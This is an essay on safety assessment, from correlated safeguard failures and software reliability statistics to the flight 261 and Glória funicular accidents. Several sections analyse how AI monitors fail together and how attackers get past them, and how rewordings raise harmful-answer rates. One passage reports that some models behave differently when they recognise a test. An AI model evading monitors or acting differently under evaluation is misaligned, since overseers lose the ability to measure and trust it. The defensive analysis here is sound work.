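- AI capabilities advance very far or very suddenly.
- The model starts pretending early in training to share its developers' goals.
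- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes the model misbehave widely.
- Checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model draws dangerous lessons from its alignment training.

A more promising pair is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai conclude that only the last condition threatens both, so they recommend research on combining them.

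Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument instead of measurement. In their table, they list one technique, iterated amplification, as not vulnerable to deception or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

Two techniques can share a failure mode without always failing together, because a failure mode here means a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. If two techniques each have a 10% chance of failing under some condition, and those failures are otherwise independent, both fail in only 1% of the cases where the condition holds. Counting shared failure modes can therefore make a combination look less safe than it is. It can also make a combination look safer than it is, because the list of seven failure modes is not exhaustive and the techniques may share one that is missing from it.

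Dung and Mai compare only techniques that shape the model itself. They leave out monitoring and safety evaluations, but consider them promising additions because these work so differently. A network rule that keeps an agent off forbidden machines, for example, does not depend on whether the agent's training succeeded.

### How much another layer can add

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed architecture for layered safeguards on generative AI, gives a formula for how a shared cause affects the chance that several detectors all miss. Suppose harm occurs only if every detector misses, and detector j misses with probability at most εⱼ. If we don't know how the misses are related, we can only say that the probability of harm is at most the smallest εⱼ. If they are independent, it is at most the product of all the εⱼ.

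Between these cases, suppose that some event, with probability at most γ, degrades all the detectors together, and that they miss independently when it does not happen. An example would be a faulty update to a model that they all use. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ.

With γ = 0.001 and detectors that each miss 1 request in 100, the limit is 0.0011 for two detectors, 0.001001 for three and practically 0.001 for ten. A company that needs to certify a probability of 0.0005 cannot reach it by adding or improving detectors. It has to reduce γ, for example by using different vendors, training data and types of input. The shared term βλT/2 has the same effect in the valve example.

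The formula limits what a company can *prove* from these assumptions, because it allows for the worst case, in which every detector misses whenever the shared event happens. The true probability may be below γ if some detectors still work. The most useful new layer is one that the shared event does not affect. Suppose the event is a jailbreak that defeats every language-model monitor, but a network rule still prevents harm in nine out of ten such cases. The rule reduces the jailbreak's contribution from 0.001 to 0.0001, which no number of similar monitors could do.

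A defender of layered safeguards can reply that partly correlated layers are still better than one. For two layers, Eslamimehr gives an exact formula, which for equal miss rates p and correlation ρ becomes

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When the miss rates are equal, ρ is the same quantity as error consistency. For two monitors that each miss 1% of dangerous requests, the formula gives:

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Improvement over one monitor |
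|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 2 times |
| 1 | 1% | None |

The reply is correct whenever the second monitor catches something that the first one misses. But adding the second monitor reduces the miss rate by at most a factor of 1/ρ, however good the monitors are. At ρ = 0.1, two monitors that each miss 1 request in 10,000 are at most ten times better than one. An attacker who tries unrelated phrasings would need about 100 attempts on average to get past one monitor that misses 1% of requests. Getting past two such monitors would take about 900 attempts if ρ = 0.1, and 10,000 if they failed independently.

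The best second monitor is therefore the one that catches the largest share of the first one's misses, rather than the one with the lowest overall miss rate. Suppose the first monitor misses 1% of dangerous requests. One candidate also misses only 1%, but it misses half of the requests that the first monitor misses, so 0.5% of dangerous requests get past both. Another candidate misses 10%, but independently of the first monitor, so only 0.1% get past both. The second candidate is the better choice, which supports Dung and Mai's advice to favour research on techniques that fail differently, even if they fail more often.

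The benefit of a second safeguard can disappear if the company loosens its safeguards because it has a backup. Advocates of N-version programming argued that each version could be less reliable, since a vote among the versions would make up for it. Suppose a company with one monitor that misses 1% of dangerous requests adds a second, then loosens both to reduce false alarms, so that each misses 5%. If their misses were independent, only 0.25% of dangerous requests would get past both. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, 2.6% would, more than twice the 1% that the single strict monitor missed.

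## How small a failure probability evidence can support

A company that says its monitor misses 1% of dangerous requests can check the figure by sending the monitor a few hundred such requests and counting the misses. If the company claims a miss rate of one in a million, a test of that size will almost certainly produce no misses, but it would almost certainly produce none even if the true rate were 100 times higher.

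### What a clean test proves

Suppose a safeguard fails on each demand with probability p, and testers run n independent trials that represent its real demands. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

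| Claim | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 10⁻⁵ per demand | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (about 530,000 years) |

The result is only an upper bound on the failure probability. A monitor that passes 3,000 trials may fail far less often than 1 time in 1,000, but this test can't establish that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials. If the testers then repair the monitor, strictly speaking they should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different monitor and the repair may have introduced a new fault.

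### Testing software for extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this kind of arithmetic to flight computers. A computer that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years to see the first failure if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

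Because programmers usually fix the bugs they find, a program's final reliability might be predictable from its rate of improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. As programmers removed six bugs from one program, its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

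Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that reliability improves more slowly as debugging continues, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each later bug takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure rate less. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

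They also asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the probability that it survives a further time t is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. The testers would have to observe a billion hours without failure before the program had a 50% chance of surviving another billion.

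Systems that receive inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculated that the wait for a failure falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second. They considered this little help for flight computers, which process ten or more inputs a second, but it helps with a reactor's emergency shutdown system or an AI monitor that seldom receives a dangerous request.

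### What other evidence adds

Engineers justify low failure probabilities by combining tests with other evidence, so they can open a bridge without first testing 3,000 of them. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much each kind of evidence contributes for software.

Physical margin provides very little evidence that software is reliable, because software failures, unlike failures of a steel support, seldom depend on how high some measurable stress is. Stress testing is therefore a poor way to measure a program's reliability, although it is a good way to find bugs.

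Field history can support very strong claims when many copies of a system have run for years. Telephone switches in the US Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. But this evidence is available only after the public has been exposed to the risk. A manufacturer can cite an older product's record, but nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

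Process evidence is the record of the methods and people that produced the program. Suppose a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its previous uses. Starting from ignorance, the probability that it succeeds again is

(n + 1)/(n + 2).

If all ten products built with a method were as reliable as required, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short. Few methods have even that record, because somebody would have to establish that each earlier product met the requirement.

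A formal proof can cover every input, which no test of a complex program can do. The proof may contain a mistake, though Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to make that much rarer. They thought the more basic problem was that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If that description omits something that happens in the real world, the program can fail even though the proof is correct.

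Bayesian statistics can combine this other evidence with test results. An assessor expresses the evidence as a prior belief about the failure rate, then updates that belief using the test results. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the median time to failure after a test with no failures is the prior median plus the length of the test. An assessor who wants a median of 1,000,000 hours but can test for only 1,000 must therefore start with a median of 999,000. The test contributes a thousandth of the final figure, and the reliability of the rest depends on how well the prior is justified.

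Specialists still disagree about whether to quantify software reliability at all. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some practitioners they respect reject probabilities for design faults as a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it. Their logic seems right to me, but the critics have a point about practice, because a number with a weak basis looks the same on paper as one with a strong basis.

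### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Any calculated failure probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), argue that for very small probabilities this assumption can matter more than the calculated figure. The overall probability of harm is

P(sound) × P(harm if sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm if flawed).

Suppose an analysis gives a probability of 10⁻⁹, there is a 10⁻³ chance that the analysis is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10⁻². Then the overall probability is

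0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the stated figure. Refining the analysis until it gives 10⁻¹² would make no noticeable difference, because almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

An analysis can rest on a false theory, apply a good theory to an incomplete model, or contain an arithmetic error. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, predicted a yield of about 6 megatons because they assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed this mistake. The isotope contributed a great deal, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

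The obvious objection is that the 10⁻³ and the 10⁻² are themselves guesses. They are, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Overall risk if harm then has probability 10⁻¹ | If 10⁻² | If 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

The objection is valid against anyone who presents 10⁻⁵ as the true risk. It does not justify the original 10⁻⁹, because leaving out the possibility of error means guessing that error adds nothing to the risk. If the probability of harm is 10⁻² when the analysis is flawed, the chance of a flaw must be below 1 in 10 million to keep error's contribution below 10⁻⁹. Almost no field has a track record that could support such confidence. For the same reason, it makes sense that the FAA does not let applicants rule out a single failure by calculation.

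A better form of the objection is that a flawed analysis need not mean a dangerous design. A support with a safety factor of eight will still hold if an engineer miscalculates its strength by 20%. In such cases the risk may be tiny even when the analysis contains an error, but the engineer needs evidence for that, such as the safety margin.

### Claim limits

Nuclear regulators refuse to credit a computer-based system with a failure probability below a certain level, whatever the calculation shows. IEC 61226, a standard on classifying nuclear control functions, suggested a limit of about 10⁻⁴ per demand for a single system whose software meets the highest quality criteria. A task force of mostly European regulators calls for extreme caution about claims below 10⁻⁴. IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, sets the limit at 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour for systems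 in frequent or continuous use.

The 10⁻⁴ limit covers the whole system, from sensors to the equipment it operates, and includes common-cause failures. A designer who installs four identical computers therefore cannot multiply their failure probabilities to claim a lower figure. Testers could check a claim of 10⁻⁴ directly, since 30,000 trials without a failure would support it with 95% confidence.

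Some plants need a lower failure probability than regulators would accept as a claim for a single computer system. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British reactor, needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, and that the proposed UK EPR reactor required 10⁻⁹. These targets apply to each plant's protection as a whole. At Sizewell B, a simpler hard-wired system backs up the computer-based one.

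Writers often cite Littlewood and Strigini as the source of a hard limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. Both men deny having proposed one and consider it absurd to apply the same limit to every system, from a few lines of code in a reactor to a national air traffic control network. A uniform limit is crude but useful in practice, because an applicant cannot get around it with a more elaborate calculation, which would not reduce the main source of doubt.

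### A channel that may be perfect

If two programs each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, a designer cannot assume that they will fail together on only 1 in a million, because the same demands may be difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) by pairing two different kinds of channel. One is a complex program with a measured failure probability. The other, which they call "possibly perfect", is so simple that it may contain no design faults.

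The two channels can fail together only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. The simple channel is either perfect or not before any demand arrives, and a difficult demand cannot change that. If the assessor knows both probabilities, it is therefore legitimate to multiply them:

P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect).

If the complex channel has a failure probability of 10⁻³ and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000. This bound assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

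In practice the assessor does not know either probability exactly, and the doubts about them may be linked. For example, both teams might have misunderstood what the plant needs. Littlewood and Rushby suggest assigning a probability C to such shared errors and assuming that both channels fail if one occurs, which gives a bound of C + (1 − C) × 10⁻⁵. If C is 10⁻³, it makes up almost all of the bound. Hardware failure needs a separate analysis, because a chip can burn out even if the design running on it is perfect.

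Littlewood and Strigini point out in their retrospective that proofs and careful development aim to eliminate faults, so evidence from them supports a probability of perfection more directly than it supports a failure rate such as 10⁻⁴. But the two complain that nobody records how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false, and an assessor would need such records to justify a figure like 1%.

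An AI monitor could be the complex channel, but it is far too complex to be the simple one. Suppose a monitor that reviews an agent's commands misses 1 in 100 attempts to reach a forbidden machine, and there is a 2% chance that the network rule contains a mistake. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then at most 1 in 5,000. If an attacker learns to defeat the monitor every time, the bound rises only to 2%, because the attacker still can't get past a rule that contains no mistake. This is one reason AI safeguards with formal proofs are attractive, provided the proof covers everything an attacker can do.

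### Test prompts and real users

An AI company can run far more trials than an aircraft manufacturer. If each test prompt takes a second and 100 run in parallel, three million prompts take about eight hours. If there were no failures, this would give a bound of one in a million on the failure probability, provided the prompts were independent and representative and somebody judged every answer correctly. These conditions limit the claim more than the number of trials does. Littlewood and Strigini noticed a similar change in ordinary software. As computers became faster, doubts shifted from the length of the test to the trustworthiness of the equipment that runs and marks it.

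Test prompts are rarely independent. Suppose a company writes 30 dangerous questions and has a model reword each one 100 times. If rewording never affected the outcome, the 3,000 prompts would amount to 30 trials, and a test with no failures would give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure probability instead of 0.1%. If rewording does matter, the prompts provide more information, but they still omit every question the company did not think of.

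Rewording a question can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model produce 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful questions. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, and to the most effective rewording of that question with probability 0.28. Nobody had designed these rewordings to defeat the model's training, as an attacker would.

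Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Extra trials do not help in that case, because they all measure the model's behaviour under test. The paper also says that developers often withhold the prompts and marking rules behind their safety claims, so outsiders cannot check whether the trials were representative.

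Marking errors also limit how small a failure probability a test can support. If an automated judge wrongly marks 1 harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, the measured failure rate will be about 10⁻⁴ even for a perfect model. A judge that misses harmful answers is more dangerous, because it can pass a model that should have failed the test.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy, for relying too much on tests of the finished model. It argues that in aerospace, a design is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and testing is only one step. Evidence about how developers chose the training data and methods would strengthen an AI safety case, but the formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) applies to that evidence too, and few AI training methods have a long record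 of producing models that proved safe in use.

The argument-error calculation shows that further testing may achieve little. If there is a 10% chance that the trials omit a technique that users will discover, and the monitor would then miss 1 dangerous request in 10, its overall miss rate is about 0.01 whether it has passed 30,000 trials or 300,000. The company would gain more by paying outsiders to look for new techniques, though even a good result will go out of date as the model and its users change.

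### Estimating rare failures of AI models

Researchers have begun to look for ways to measure rare failures without waiting for them to happen. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how to estimate how often inputs from a specified distribution produce a given output when random sampling is too slow. They used small language models with one, two and four layers and outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To learn the true probabilities, they ran more than four billion random inputs for each model and input type, but they limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

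The more accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the altered sampling. An input that is 10,000 times as common in the altered sample as in the original distribution counts as one ten-thousandth of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton's other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity or output scores and estimates how often that distribution would produce the output. It was less accurate, but can in principle work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. Both approaches beat random sampling, but the experiments covered only single-token outputs (a token is a word or part of one) and artificial inputs made of independently chosen tokens.

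Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and found that methods that search for inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. In a safety assessment, that could make a real hazard look impossible. The strongest earlier extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method was less biased, but its errors varied more from one output to another and included some severe underestimates. It did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while the earlier extrapolation method did best when underestimates counted much more. A company assessing a catastrophic risk might therefore reasonably prefer the extrapolation method.

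Angell and colleagues studied larger models and realistic harmful questions. They estimated how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question repeatedly. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each of 313 questions, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled per question, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer. A test with one answer per question would have missed most of these questions.

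They estimated the rates by altering the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely and then applying importance sampling. The results matched those of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. Their check used 10,000 ordinary samples per question. If none of those samples contains a harmful answer, the rule of three shows only that the probability is below 3 × 10⁻⁴. Estimates such as 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ are therefore extrapolations that nobody has confirmed by direct counting. The method also needs access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

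The newest method does not alter the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers in parallel and pause at intervals. They copy partial answers that seem to be heading towards harm, drop some of the others, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. With 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, their average estimates came closer to the reference values than those from Angell and colleagues' method:

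| Type of harmful request | Reference probability | Error, Angell and colleagues' method | Error, Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 31% | 14% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 44% | 16% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 129% | 26% |

These events are not very rare, and the reference values are uncertain too. The 0.25% comes from about 25 harmful answers in 10,000, so its relative standard error is roughly 20%. Liu and colleagues also tested a much rarer event (probability about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵) in a small story-writing model. One version of their method averaged 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. A company that ran the method once could easily get an estimate several times too high or too low.

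A company also needs to know about questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the probability p that a model responds to each test question with the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of questions that score at least as high. They extend the line to forecast p for the most dangerous question in a much larger set.

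For requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of questions at most 1,000 times larger than the test set. A company with 1,000 test questions and a billion real ones would have to extrapolate a further thousandfold, without checking whether the linear trend continues. Jones and colleagues also assumed that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions, so the forecasts do not cover attackers who change their questions after seeing how the model responds.

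## Ageing, wear and the limits of a fixed failure probability

Test evidence describes a safeguard at the time of the test. Steel cracks, rubber hardens and screw threads wear away in service, so a failure probability that was right for a new part may be far too low for the same part ten years later.

### Failure rates that change with age

The failure rate at a given age is the rate at which parts that have survived to that age fail. It often falls at first, as units with manufacturing defects break and drop out. It may then stay roughly level for years, while most failures come from chance events such as voltage surges, and it rises once the survivors start to wear out. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve. Test-interval formulas such as λT/2 assume a constant rate, so they hold only on the level part of the curve, within a stated useful life that ends before wear-out begins.

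The Weibull distribution can describe all three phases. The probability that a part has failed by age t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/η)^m),

where η is the characteristic life, the age by which about 63% of parts have failed, and m is the shape. The failure rate falls with age if m is below 1, stays constant if m = 1 and rises if m is above 1.

Suppose a support has shape 3 and a characteristic life of 20 years. Its chance of failing in the first year is about (1/20)³, or 0.0125%. If it has survived nine years, its chance of failing in the tenth is

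1 − e^(−(10³ − 9³)/20³) = 1 − e^(−271/8,000) ≈ 3.3%.

| Year of service | Chance that a surviving part fails during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125% |
| 5 | 0.76% |
| 10 | 3.3% |
| 15 | 7.6% |
| 20 | 13% |

About 12% of these supports fail within ten years. A constant failure rate of 1.25% a year would give the same total, so a manufacturer could truthfully quote 1.25% as the ten-year average. But that is 100 times the true rate for a new support and less than half the true rate for one in its tenth year.

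Field records can mislead in the same way. A manufacturer that follows 1,000 of these supports for three years should expect about three failures. If it follows 300 of them for ten years without replacing any, it should expect about 35. Both records cover roughly 3,000 years of service, but the first includes no old supports.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

An aircraft's horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at the tail, and its angle helps control whether the nose points up or down. On the MD-83, a motor sets this angle by turning a long screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut attached to the tail fin. The nut's threads hold the stabilizer in place against the force of the air.

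On 31 January 2000 the jackscrew jammed on flight 261 from Mexico to San Francisco. According to AVM Magazine's *From C-Check to Tragedy*, an investigator's account, the screw came free when the pilots ran the motor again. It pulled up through the nut until a stop at its lower end caught it, and the aircraft dived. The pilots regained some control, but the stop could not hold the load on the tail and broke nine minutes later. The aircraft fell into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board.

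The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003), attributes the accident to excessive wear of the nut's threads, which the airline had not lubricated enough. The nut had two separate spiral threads, so it looked redundant, but both wore away together.

An NTSB list of evidence includes a 1967 design memorandum about these nuts wearing too fast, so the manufacturer knew of the problem. Mechanics tracked the wear with an end play check, pushing and pulling on the stabilizer and measuring how far the screw moved within the nut. According to AVM Magazine, a new assembly had less than 0.010 inch of play, and mechanics had to replace one with more than 0.040 inch.

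In September 1997 mechanics measured the play on this aircraft at exactly 0.040 inch and planned to replace the nut. Others then measured it at 0.033 inch and got the same result on five further checks, according to the work card quoted in Code7700's *Case Study Alaska Airlines 261*. The aircraft went back into service with the old nut. Normal wear was about 0.001 inch per 1,000 flight hours, so the difference between the two readings was equal to about 7,000 flight hours of wear.

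After that check the nut wore about 12 times faster than normal and would have passed the limit within about 600 hours. Between 1985 and 1996 the airline had lengthened the interval between end play checks from 5,000 flight hours to 30 months, or about 9,550 hours, and the interval between lubrications from 700 hours to eight months, or about 2,550 hours. The nut failed about 8,900 hours after its last check.

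The long interval between checks left a wide margin only if grease reached the nut's threads. A nut at the permitted limit has lost about 22% of its thread thickness, and this one had lost about 90% when it failed. At the normal rate, which assumes greased threads, that much wear would have taken roughly 110,000 hours from the 1997 reading, more than eleven times the interval. But the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* notes that, after the crash, investigators found the grease passage plugged with dry residue. A check at the old interval of 5,000 hours would have found about 0.09 inch of play, more than twice the limit but still well short of failure.

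The NTSB named both extensions, and the FAA's approval of them, as contributing factors. Each extension made the other more dangerous, because a missed lubrication caused more wear when lubrication was less frequent, and that wear had longer to grow when checks were less frequent. When the FAA ordered all operators of the type to inspect their jackscrews, two more aircraft were found to have severely worn nuts. Both belonged to Alaska Airlines, which suggests that the airline's maintenance was a more likely cause than a single defective nut.

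The board also blamed the lack of any mechanism to keep the aircraft safe once the threads had failed. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) reports that, after a fierce debate, the board did not call for a redesign but asked the FAA to require fail-safe mechanisms if practical.

### The Glória funicular

The Glória funicular in Lisbon carried passengers up a steep street in two cars. A cable running around a wheel at the top of the hill connected the cars, so they balanced each other and their motors only had to overcome friction and any difference in load. On 3 September 2025, the cable gave way after the cars had moved about six metres. The lower car rolled back a short distance and stopped. The upper car ran about 170 metres downhill, derailed on a bend and hit a building, and sixteen people died.

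The Portuguese accident investigation office, GPIAAF, has not finished its investigation, so any account of the causes is provisional. Its most recent full report is the preliminary one of October 2025. SOL's *Relatório final sobre acidente do ascensor da Glória só deverá ser conhecido* (2026) summarises a progress note from August 2026 that puts the final report near the end of March 2027.

GPIAAF's *Nota Informativa* (2025), published three days after the accident, reports that the cable broke inside the fixing that joined it to the upper car. The cable was on day 337 of a 600-day service life, and its breaking load when new was about 662 kN. A full car weighs roughly 17 tonnes and pulls on the cable with about 30 kN on the average slope of 18%. The cable's nominal safety factor, ignoring jolts and bending, was therefore above 20, compared with eight in IEC's example of a support that may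 be used without a backup.

O Cidadão's *Cabo do elevador da Glória reprovado no relatório preliminar do acidente* (2025) quotes the preliminary report's findings that the cable also did not meet the specification of Carris, the operator, was not certified to carry people, and was unsuitable for use with swivels at its ends, which the Glória had. GPIAAF cannot yet say whether any of this contributed to the break. Identical cables had lasted 601 days on the Glória and 606 days on a similar line, the Lavra, and the investigators are certain that other factors played a part.

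That two cables lasted their full service life is weak evidence that a third will. With no failures in two trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a cable fails during its service life is 78%. GPIAAF wrote in its first note that this type of cable had been used on the line for about six years, but Lusa's *Lisbon funicular cable in use since 2022, not 2019* (2025) reports that GPIAAF corrected this in its preliminary report.

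Carris also missed a possible warning. The first cable of this type stretched so much in December 2022 that workers had to cut 4.5 metres off it. SOL's *O cabo avisou duas vezes e o fabricante também* (2026) cites an unnamed source who says the second stretched in the same way in 2024. Carris's engineers had not taken part in accepting new cables since 2020, and warehouse staff checked only the quantity.

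The broken strands show that the cable failed gradually and in several different ways, so it was already damaged before the last trip. But nobody could see the break point without dismantling the swivel. Staff had recorded a monthly cable inspection two days before the accident, and The Portugal News (2025) quotes GPIAAF's finding that such records did not match the work actually done. Better record-keeping would not have exposed the break point, although the investigators don't yet know whether the visible cable nearby showed any sign of trouble.

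An outside audit by CATIM, a Portuguese engineering centre, found no evidence that anyone had tested the cable magnetically after its installation in 2024, according to Diário de Notícias' *Funiculares de Lisboa. Relatórios de auditoria externa confirmam desconformidades nos cabos*. Such a test can reveal broken wires inside a cable, but may not work at an end enclosed in a metal fixing.

The designers had planned for a cable failure. If the cable lost tension, each car's air brake was meant to apply at full force. A device at the top wheel would also cut the electricity, which should have had the same effect. The device cut the power as intended, and the driver quickly applied both the air brake and the hand brake. GPIAAF concluded that the brakes were too weak to stop the moving cars unless the cable balanced their weight, so they were not a redundant system. Carlos Neves, a mechanical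 engineer interviewed for Observador's *Este elevador morreu*, similarly said that the funicular had an emergency system but no redundancy.

The brakes probably slowed the car. A car rolling freely down that slope for 170 metres would reach about 85 km/h, but the preliminary report estimates the first impact at 41 to 49 km/h, so braking and friction must have absorbed more than half of the energy. Whether the power cut disabled the air brake is still in dispute. Euronews (2025) reports that it did, which contradicts GPIAAF's description of the design, and the investigators have since added the electrical circuit to their tests.

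Daily service could not reveal this weakness. The cars had already made 53 trips that day and stopped safely each time, but the cable was always attached, so those stops were no evidence that the brakes could hold a car without it.

### Life limits and mandatory inspections

The simplest way safety codes limit ageing is to retire a part at a fixed age, whatever its condition. Aircraft manufacturers set such limits for many landing-gear parts, counted in landings. If the owner of the Weibull support replaces it every five years, the chance of a failure within 20 years falls from 63% to about 6%. Replacement would make no difference if the failure rate were constant, and it would make failure more likely if the rate fell with age, because each new part might have a manufacturing defect.

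A life limit is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The Glória cable was well within its 600-day limit, but that limit gave little assurance because nobody had qualified the cable for the job.

Inspection suits parts that deteriorate measurably before they break. Inspections have to be frequent enough to find the damage in time to act, even if it grows unusually fast. After flight 261, the FAA required end play checks every 2,000 flight hours and lubrication every 650. A nut that passed a check at the limit and then wore as fast as the accident nut would go through about four more checks before failing. Checks every 2,000 hours would therefore find the wear in time even with the same neglect that destroyed the aircraft, whereas the interval of 9,550 hours was too long.

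It also matters who may change the interval. Airlines can often lengthen ordinary maintenance intervals as they gain experience, with the regulator's approval. Certification maintenance requirements, the mandatory checks that an aircraft's safety assessment relies on, are harder to change. To do one less often, an airline has to address the original safety argument as well as its own maintenance record.

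Condition monitoring replaces some periodic checks with continuous measurement, for example by vibration sensors on a gearbox or detectors for metal particles in its oil. It can catch damage that grows too quickly for scheduled checks, if engineers know which reading should trigger an alarm and how much time then remains before failure.

For physical parts, these duties also address the NRC staff's concern that a low failure probability must stay low. Sometimes the right response is to take the safeguard out of service. Diário de Notícias' *GPIAAF formaliza recomendações de segurança aceites por Carris e IMT* lists GPIAAF's recommendation that Carris keep its funiculars closed until independent specialists have reassessed how the cables are attached and whether the brakes work.

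### Ageing that inspection cannot see

The airline could measure the wear in the jackscrew but did so too rarely. The damage to the Glória cable was out of sight, so more frequent visual inspections would not have found it. The operator would have had to open the fixing, or periodically cut off the end of the cable and form a new end.

Other kinds of ageing are invisible even when the part is on a workbench. Neutrons from a reactor's core gradually make the steel of the pressure vessel more brittle without cracking it. Operators therefore put samples of the same steel inside the vessel, nearer to the core than the wall is, and every few years they take some out and break them in a laboratory. The samples receive neutrons faster than the wall does, so they show how brittle the wall will become.

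Without such a substitute, the designer has to retire the part early or provide a backup. CATIM's audit shows the value of a backup. The Santa Justa lift in Lisbon also had cables that met the wrong standard, but it hangs from 12 of them, and the auditors considered its attachments safe.

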